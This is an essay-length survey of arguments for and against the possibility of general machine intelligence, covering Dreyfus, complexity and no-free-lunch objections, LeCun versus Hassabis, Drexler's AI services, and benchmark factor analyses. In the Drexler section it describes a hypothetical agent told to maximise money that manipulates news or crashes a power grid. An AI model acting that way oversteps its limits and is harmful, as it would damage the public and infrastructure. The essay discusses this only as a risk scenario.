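In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus criticised researchers who tried to produce intelligence by programming a computer with facts and rules. Drawing on everyday skills such as driving, he argued that experts do not work that way. A learner changes gear at the speed the instructor names, whereas an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, and usually cannot say how.

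Dreyfus argued that discovering any rules a driver follows unconsciously would not be enough to program the skill, because every rule needs judgement about when it applies. "Offer a guest a drink" is a good rule, but what to offer depends on whether the guest is a child, is about to drive or has come to fix the boiler. Further rules could cover those cases, but they would have exceptions too. People avoid this regress because having a body, needs and an upbringing among other people gives them a background familiarity with the world. In Dreyfus's view, this familiarity is not a list of facts, so nobody could type it into a computer.

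The history of rule-based AI largely supports his argument. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades entering millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge by hand, but it never produced a machine with the common sense of a child.

The objection in its original form doesn't apply to learning systems, because a network can pick up patterns that neither its developers nor the experts can state. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go, a game whose masters often explain their moves by saying that they felt right. After that, people could no longer plausibly argue that a computer can't have a skill merely because nobody can put it into words.

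Dreyfus anticipated this reply in the 1992 edition of his book. He accepted that neural networks do not need explicit rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and he thought a network would learn the one a person would only if it had human needs and desires and something like a human body.

Language models have none of these, yet they handle cases like the guest's drink very well. They were trained on an enormous amount of writing by people who do have bodies, and it contains much more of the background than Dreyfus expected. The objection is still strong for skills that writing captures poorly, such as an experienced nurse's judgement. It also applies to manual skills, but these mostly fall outside a claim about cognitive tasks.

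Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a stronger version. They say that an unconscious practical intelligence underlies the rest of human thinking, and that no relevant training data for it could ever exist. The claim that such data could never exist is hard to justify, because cameras and sensors can record a nurse at work. A machine can also practise in a simulation and learn from the results, which is how AlphaGo's successors learned Go without any human games. It is an open question whether recordings and simulations capture what matters to the nurse, and finding out would probably be expensive.

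### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith first set out their main argument in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems, whose parts affect one another in ways that depend on context and whose range of possible states keeps changing. A human being in a natural and social environment is a complex system. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, as Landgrebe and Smith argue, faster hardware would make no difference.

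The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases at once. The argument uses an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across all players rises by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected holding for each dollar staked is about $131, while the median player has about half a cent.

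Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning has a similar weakness. The theory that guarantees a network's good performance on new examples assumes that they come from the same distribution as its training examples. People keep encountering situations outside that distribution. A model may therefore do extremely well in training and testing and still have no guarantee of doing well in use.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a system can succeed without one. Peters's gamble is also non-ergodic, and the arithmetic above models it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that real complex systems are not so simple. That may be so, but then the lack of ergodicity cannot be what makes those systems impossible to model. They also say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. Since they are strict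 materialists, they have to accept that a physical object can do this without the guarantee.

Deutsch's physical version of the Church–Turing thesis seems to contradict them directly, but they reply that a simulation would need the brain's exact equations and starting state. A brain contains about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure. This is a good reply to anyone who treats Deutsch's principle as a practical method. However, they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known. This concedes most of the first step, and their remaining argument is about what people can find out.

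In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, Rapaport (2023) focuses on the claim that nobody can model complex systems, which could mean that no known method works or that no method could ever work. Rapaport finds that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. They have no proof comparable to Turing's in 1936, which derived a contradiction from the assumption that there is a general test for programs that never finish. They say that modelling complex systems would take a revolution in mathematics, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled one out.

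Rapaport also rejects their premise that the only way to build a general intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system. He argues that a simulation would be enough, by which he means a system that produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method. The simulation need not be perfect, because a machine only has to perform within the human range. People drive badly, misunderstand one another and act on incomplete models of the world, since a complete model would contain too much detail to use. Rapaport remarks that a machine that failed to understand a pun might still rule the world. Such a machine might also cause lesser harms.

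The book also predicted that people could not even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Less than a year later, Rapaport answered that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he did not think it understood what it was saying.

Landgrebe and Smith now argue that test scores exaggerate what such systems can do, partly because test questions leak into the training data. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a popular coding benchmark, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them and signs that models had seen some of the solutions. Leaks inflate scores, but the auditors had chosen problems that a strong model kept failing, and the flaws included tests that rejected correct solutions, which make a model look worse than it is. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks do not show that AGI is impossible.

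### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have a proof of the kind Rapaport asked for. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. But they claim that finding it by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that the search is hopeless in practice. For example, if the time doubled with each extra bit of input, a computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years for a 100-bit input.

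Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has every advantage. She can use any learning method, present or future, and her data are free of errors. Each item pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour that a person might show in it. She must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that meets this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. A behaviour chosen at random therefore has a |B_s| / |B| chance of being human-like. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, that chance is 1%. The number *n* is the length in bits of a situation's description, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as *n* grows. Ingenia's program only has to beat random choice by that margin, and her method only has to find such a program some of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues call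 this task AI-by-Learning.

To prove that it is intractable, they use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the data pair strings of bits with yes-or-no answers, and the solver knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. It sounds easy to tell which, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. (Like most results of this kind, this relies on the standard but unproved assumption that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast method of solution.)

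Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could apply it to the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this a number of times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and if not, there is probably none. Ingenia would then have a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no fast solution, so her method cannot exist.

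Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning. Building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole.

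In a published reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) accepts most of the mathematics but denies that it applies to people. He points out that the proof works only if Ingenia's method can learn from *any* data that a computer can efficiently generate. That includes the output of a cryptographic scrambling function, which is much like the program whose replies Turing defied anyone to predict. Human behaviour is far more orderly. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A method could therefore learn from human behaviour and fail completely on scrambled numbers. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently, and Guerzhoy thinks the theorem shows no more than that.

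He tests the proof by replacing "behaving like a person" with "labelling the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of pictures. Every line of the mathematics stays the same, so the theorem would also show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. The same proof would apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones. The conclusion must therefore not follow from the mathematics.

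Guerzhoy doubts that the proof is easy to repair. Any repair would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has, and would have to account for the built-in biases of learning methods. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a structure well suited to natural images, and some other structure may suit human behaviour. One could argue that human behaviour includes the unlearnable cases, because people with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm. But learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps, and if somebody removes those steps, the task is no longer a natural one. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that learning a human mind is infeasible, but does not claim to have shown that it is feasible.

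The strongest remaining argument for van Rooij's position is that people cope with an unlimited range of situations, so a learner that imitates them must too. But an unlimited range can still be orderly, as the sentences of a language are. The 2026 paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* finds the same weakness in many arguments of this type, because a result about the hardest possible cases may not hold for typical ones.

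Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated their conclusion in an article for psychologists, without fixing the proof. Radboud University reports that they compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind. It is less reassuring about harm, because a smuggler can use a tide table to plan a night landing without understanding the tides.

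### What the AI proofs of 2026 change

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November 2026. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows far faster as the grid gets larger. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

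Machines have the insight needed for deep new mathematics. In principle, a computer could always have found a proof of VP ≠ VNP by checking every possible proof in order of length, but this would have taken longer than the age of the universe. Finding a proof in a practical amount of time requires recognising which ideas are promising, which is much of what mathematicians mean by insight.

Machine proofs do not affect the logic of the Gödel argument. Lean accepts a proof only if it follows fixed rules, so a formal system can prove every theorem Lean has checked, whereas Gödel's G is a statement that the system cannot prove. A machine could settle every famous conjecture without proving its own G. The argument fails instead because mathematicians do not know that they are consistent.

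The proofs count against a prediction that Landgrebe and Smith published on 9 October. They wrote that machines would not cope with sequences of text "absent from their training material", and a proof that nobody had found could hardly have been in that material. The proofs don't refute their broader thesis, which concerns conversation and other open-ended settings, because mathematics has strict rules. The Ingenia theorem is about imitating people, so a machine that proves what people had failed to prove for 167 years is not a counterexample to it. But such a machine does show that a system can solve problems like these even if it is a poor copy of a human mind.

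The success of artificial systems in mathematics weakens Dreyfus's objection somewhat, since a mathematician's sense of which approach will work is a good example of a skill that nobody can write down. But a proof is another task with a clear answer, so this success is much weaker evidence about skills such as calming a frightened patient.

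## The case that intelligence is specialised

Other critics expect machines to surpass people at most things that matter, but deny that one general machine will do it. They think no mind or program is general, including the human mind, because each is good at some tasks at the expense of others. They therefore expect progress to produce many strong systems with limited ranges. This would undermine the third of the five steps, that one system or method would cover all the tasks. Many of these critics cite a family of theorems about learning.

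### No free lunch

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, under which every method of learning from examples is right about unseen cases half the time on average if all possible yes-or-no problems count equally.

For example, suppose a shop is either open or closed on each of three days. A schedule is then a function that assigns yes or no to each day, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions.

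| Schedule | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Guess "same as Tuesday" | Guess "opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open | open | right | wrong |
| 2 | open | open | closed | wrong | right |
| 3 | open | closed | open | wrong | right |
| 4 | open | closed | closed | right | wrong |
| 5 | closed | open | open | right | wrong |
| 6 | closed | open | closed | wrong | right |
| 7 | closed | closed | open | wrong | right |
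| 8 | closed | closed | closed | right | wrong |

Someone learns that the shop was open on Monday and closed on Tuesday. Only schedules 3 and 4 fit, and they disagree about Wednesday, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same happens with every other pair of answers for Monday and Tuesday. The last two columns show that two opposite rules each get four right out of eight, as does any other rule. More evidence does not help, because even if the shop has been open for 1,000 days in a row, exactly two schedules still fit, and they disagree about day 1,001.

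In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem as proof that general intelligence does not exist. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world is far more regular than most of the worlds the no free lunch theorem covers. The theorem gives every possible world equal weight, and in nearly all of them the past is no guide to the future. In the real world, shops do not set their hours at random. People can work on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for, because what they learned on Earth about cause and effect still holds there.

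Yudkowsky also showed how one method can be more general than another without being good at everything. His example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *m* heads and *n* tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (m + 1) / (m + n + 2) on the next toss, so after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. A specialist who knows that the coin lands heads 73% of the time does better at first. But the rule gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, where the specialist predicts badly. A person is more general still. If the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person sees the pattern and predicts every toss.

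Goldblum and colleagues looked for this kind of regularity in real data. Like Legg and Hutter, they measured it by the length of the shortest program. The chance that random data can be compressed by 100 bits or more is below one in 10^29, but real datasets can be compressed a great deal. The regularities also seem to be similar across subjects. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks fitted the correct answers more readily than random ones.

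The theorem therefore does not rule out a system that learns a very wide range of useful tasks. However, these experiments do not show that one learner could acquire every human ability, since predicting whether a flight will be delayed from a table of past flights is a well-defined problem with a known answer.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, restated the case against general intelligence on a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory.

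Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well at every computable task. Hassabis accepted that no finite system can do this, and that any practical system has to specialise to some extent in the tasks it is learning. He called a system general if its design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and today's large AI models roughly meet this definition. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

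Hassabis's answer about chess is good because inventing the game, running tournaments and writing programs that beat the champion all show a breadth of ability that a chess rating does not measure. His theoretical point is weaker, because a task that a machine can compute may still be impossible in practice for it to learn.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. This is true, but most of the problems people can't handle are like the random shop schedules. There are about 10^90 possible schedules for 300 days, and nobody has any reason to learn one picked at random.

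*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a thought experiment from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines a device that scrambles a child's fibres in a fixed but random order from infancy, and he is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has tried this, but his prediction is plausible, and the ability the child would lack is a useful one. The scrambled signal still contains the whole scene, and a computer could work out which fibres belong side by side from how often they are active together. If LeCun is right, the brain depends on assumptions about its input that a different learner could do without.

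Even so, human blind spots cannot refute the claim that a machine could do every *human* cognitive task, because a machine with the same blind spots could still do all those tasks. LeCun's argument counts against the claim only if the machine has blind spots that people do not have.

Hassabis and LeCun agreed more about large language models than their quarrel suggests. At Davos in January 2026, both said that these models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). They said this more than seven months before Astra was released. LeCun has since said that real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. By that standard, hardly any human experts show intelligence in their work, because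 they rely on years of training to solve new problems.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up AGI as a goal. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and find that each popular definition fails. Legg and Hutter's measure covers all computable environments, and no system with finite resources could do well across so many. Defining AGI as matching a well-educated adult is feasible but inconsistent, because people are not general. The standard in OpenAI's charter, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, would require an ever-growing set of tests.

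The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this complaint and reply that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a whole field. That may be so, but one can make a claim about every human cognitive task without using the word.

Their argument that specialised systems will outperform general ones is more substantial. A system has limited energy and computation, and what it uses on one task is unavailable for another. Training on several tasks at once can also worsen performance when the tasks require conflicting changes to the network's adjustable numbers, which researchers call negative transfer. The main example is AlphaFold, a system from Hassabis's own company that succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins with a design and training meant for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people should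 not expect one AI both to work out protein shapes and to do the laundry.

The budget argument works only if the tasks have little in common. A network that learns grammar from novels can use it in contracts, so the second task takes fewer resources than the first. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Goldblum and colleagues point out that researchers have replaced many specialised programs for text and images with a single type of network, the transformer, which also counts partly against Goldfeder and colleagues' position.

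They also allow that a single system might match the specialists if it specialised internally, as in a "mixture of experts", where a router sends each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks. This exception makes the thesis hard to test, since almost any successful general system could turn out to have specialised parts. It also makes the thesis less relevant to safety, because a product that helps with both chemistry and bookkeeping is a general system for every practical purpose, however it works inside.

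They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI is capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. It need not have all the skills at once, but the standard is otherwise higher than that of most definitions of AGI, which only require a machine to match people.

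### Symbols and the physical world

LeCun doubts that today's methods will generalise to every human cognitive task. He argues that they handle discrete symbols well but not continuous, noisy data. A language model picks each token, which is a word or part of a word, from a fixed list, and it can give every item on the list a probability. There is no such list of possible next frames for a video. A single frame may contain a million pixels, and most of the detail, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is both unpredictable and unimportant. On the podcast LeCun said that "tokenizing the world" would not work.

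Goldfeder and colleagues prefer systems that learn a compact description of a scene and predict how that description will change. Such a system might predict that a falling glass will break without predicting where each splinter will land. This would give it a world model, an internal simulation in which it could try out actions before taking them.

They also object that errors in language models build up. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each token and never recovers, the chance that *n* tokens are all correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but models can recover by checking their work and going back. The AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP are long arguments that one uncorrected mistake could have ruined, and Lean accepted them.

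LeCun's point about continuous data is harder to dismiss. But if he is right, the weakness mostly affects tasks that involve seeing and moving. Program code, contracts and emails consist of symbols, so hacking and written fraud are among the tasks that suit the current method best.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet no longer rests his case on the no-free-lunch theorem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he accepts that the tasks that matter in this universe are not an even sample of all possible tasks. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the test differs from the practice (the generalisation difficulty).

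Suppose two players with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 20 million. They would have the same chess rating, but the first would be far more intelligent under Chollet's definition. ARC Prize explains that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can raise it with unlimited training data. ARC Prize bases its definition of AGI on Chollet's definition of intelligence.

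Chollet's definition always refers to a range of tasks, and he thinks the human range is wide but limited. Yampolskiy quotes several of his examples. People cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or picture four dimensions. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when experimenters asked for the *longest* route, people did worse than a simple program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look similar mathematically, but only the first resembles anything people do in daily life. Chollet therefore calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues, who say their SAI is closest to his definition, think he should drop the word altogether.

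The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people ordinarily mean by the word. An old doctor who has stopped learning new skills, for example, may still be very intelligent.

The distinction between having a skill and learning it efficiently matters for harmful tasks mainly where examples are scarce. The internet contains millions of fraudulent emails, so a developer can train a system to write them. Detailed records of successful attacks on power grids are rare, so a system would have to learn how to attack one from little data or by combining more common skills.

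In the summary of his December 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization". Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 nine months later show that AI systems kept improving at unfamiliar puzzles, though the gains may have come from later stages of training.

### Ability as a collection of services

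LeCun and Chollet are mainly concerned with what a single system can learn. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that broad ability could instead come from "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating or designing engines. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones. A user might see a single interface and not know how many systems had worked on a request.

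Drexler sketched how such a collection of services might handle any task. Software would represent each task as a long list of numbers, so that similar tasks sit close together in an abstract space, and each service would cover a region of that space. A new request would go to the nearest suitable service. If no service covered it, a development service would train a new system to do so. The collection could therefore keep extending its range even though each service stayed narrow. Drexler regarded this as general intelligence in the full sense and wrote that the "C" in CAIS was effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

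He doubted that developers would get the same breadth by training one undifferentiated system on everything. Witty conversation and skilful driving, for instance, have different inputs and different standards of success. Separate components can also share knowledge. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a self-driving car could benefit from a model of human behaviour trained on much more than traffic.

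This has proved only partly right. Agents do use separate tools, and Astra checked a proof that another model had found. But the components are often very broad. The same language model may translate a letter, debug a program and explain a tax form. In Drexler's picture, different services would do these jobs.

Drexler hoped that his model would make AI safer, because a translation service can know a great deal about the world and still do nothing except translate. But he thought the services could still build a risky general agent for anyone who wanted one, and that they "could further empower bad actors", though they could also help to detect them. He imagined someone giving a learning system access to the internet and telling it to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet that share prices would fall and then manipulate the news, or crash a power grid, to make them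 fall.

### Harm from specialists

If separately designed specialist systems cover every human task between them, step 3 fails as worded, because no single system or method covers them all. Drexler's proposal is a borderline case, since an automated process that builds a specialist for any task on request is arguably one method. In either case, steps 4 and 5 may still hold, because the specialists may cover the harmful tasks too, and people who intend harm may be able to use them.

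Some narrow systems can already help a spy or a thief in ways that no unaided person could. Yampolskiy's examples include recovering passwords from the sound of typing and using a light bulb as a microphone. He agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is not general, but he finds this alarming, because a machine without human limits could do things that people would never think to guard against. He adds that an AI could be dangerous without being general if it were better than people "in a few strategic domains".

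Specialisation offers some protection. AlphaFold cannot write a fraudulent email, and a company can withhold one dangerous service while still selling the others. But a criminal might be able to combine services that are harmless separately. Translation, voice imitation and a search of public records could together support a convincing telephone fraud. Each provider would see only part of the scheme, which could make it harder to detect than a single request to a general system.

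LeCun's side of the debate also expects machines to exceed people at the things that matter. The definition of SAI covers any task that people can do, with no exception for harmful ones. For tasks beyond human ability, it requires "utility", but Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to define that, so a new poison could qualify because it is useful to a poisoner. LeCun is less worried because he thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, but this does not address misuse by people.

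## Whether one general ability explains AI test scores

Researchers have run hundreds of models on overlapping sets of benchmarks, and models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. This counts against LeCun, because if intelligence were as specialised as he thinks, a system's score on one kind of test should predict its score on another poorly. The cause of the pattern is unclear, but it matters for harmful tasks. If a single ability drives all the scores, a developer who improves a model at law or chemistry also improves it at tasks nobody meant to teach it.

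### From human g to AI benchmarks

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who were good at one subject tended to be good at others, even subjects as different as classics and music. Psychologists have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in almost every set of mental tests. Spearman attributed it to a general factor, *g*, that contributes to performance on every test. In a typical set of tests, *g* accounts for a little under half of the differences between people's scores. Psychologists still dispute whether *g* is one thing in the brain or a summary of many overlapping causes.

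Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in this sense describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A group of machines that can only add and multiply would have a strong general factor if the ones that added well also multiplied well. AGI is a claim about how many tasks a system can do, so evidence for a general factor is not automatically evidence for AGI. Across 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, Krakauer found strong positive correlations among scores on 14 benchmarks.

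Earlier studies found different numbers of factors behind language models' test scores. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one and published further evidence for it with Gignac in 2024. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such conflicts arise partly because factors mean little unless the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people, and AI systems may need different ones.

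Epoch AI has measured how similarly benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

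The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this agreement into a single number for each model. METR relied on Anthropic's version of it to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

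C_m is the capability of model *m*, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The function σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%. The slope α_b (alpha) sets how quickly scores rise with capability. It is high when a benchmark's questions are similarly hard, because a model that can answer one of them can answer most of the others.

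Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. The table uses their capability estimates for three OpenAI models to calculate expected scores on WinoGrande and on a harder, hypothetical benchmark.

| Model | Capability | WinoGrande (difficulty 0, slope 1) | Invented benchmark (difficulty 2.5, slope 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
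| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

For GPT-5 on the invented benchmark, the calculation is 4 × (2.65 − 2.5) = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 65%. The capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 produces a score difference of 10 percentage points on the easy test and 62 on the hard one. Ho and colleagues wanted a common scale because a single benchmark measures progress only while models score in the middle of its range.

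An algorithm starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. WinoGrande's values must be fixed because many solutions would otherwise fit equally well. For example, adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

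Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as scores from other models link the two sets of benchmarks.

One number per model fits the data well. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. This is a weak test, because the algorithm had already used those scores to estimate the capabilities. METR's time horizons are a better test. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models that had both, and kept the rest to check it. Capability accounted for 85% of the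 variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. However, METR's tasks mostly involve software, so this result does not show that the index predicts performance in fields far from software.

Epoch AI now publishes the index on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

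### Claudiness

A second method, principal component analysis, does not assume that one number is enough. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied it to the data behind the index. The first component's large weights were all positive, and it captured about half the variance, much as g does in people. Burnham had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

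The second component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham did not recognise this pattern, but a colleague identified it as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's.

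Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each require their own work, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Burnham considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product.

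Later models show the same unevenness. Epoch calculates separate indexes for maths and software engineering. A maths score of 170 means that a model does as well on maths benchmarks as expected for a model with a general score of 170. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better at software engineering than their general scores predict. Claude's shortfall in maths may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

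GPT-6 Astra is stronger in maths than in software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it a general score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, led a new test covering 11 professional fields in November but was still "bad at software engineering", according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

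These differences are real but small compared with those between model generations. Astra's maths and software scores are six points apart, about five months of progress at the recent pace, while the original GPT-4 is 40 points below Astra. Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 means little, because Epoch's 90% intervals for recent models extend about three points either way.

### Weaknesses that all models share

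The index compares models only with one another. If every model is equally bad at something, their scores on it do not vary, so neither a correlation nor a component analysis can detect the weakness. Finding it requires comparing the models with people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison. The paper, whose 33 authors include the sceptic Gary Marcus, is the source of the definition based on a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from over a century of human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a system that passes every test scores 100%.

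| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, inferring what others think | 0% | 7% |
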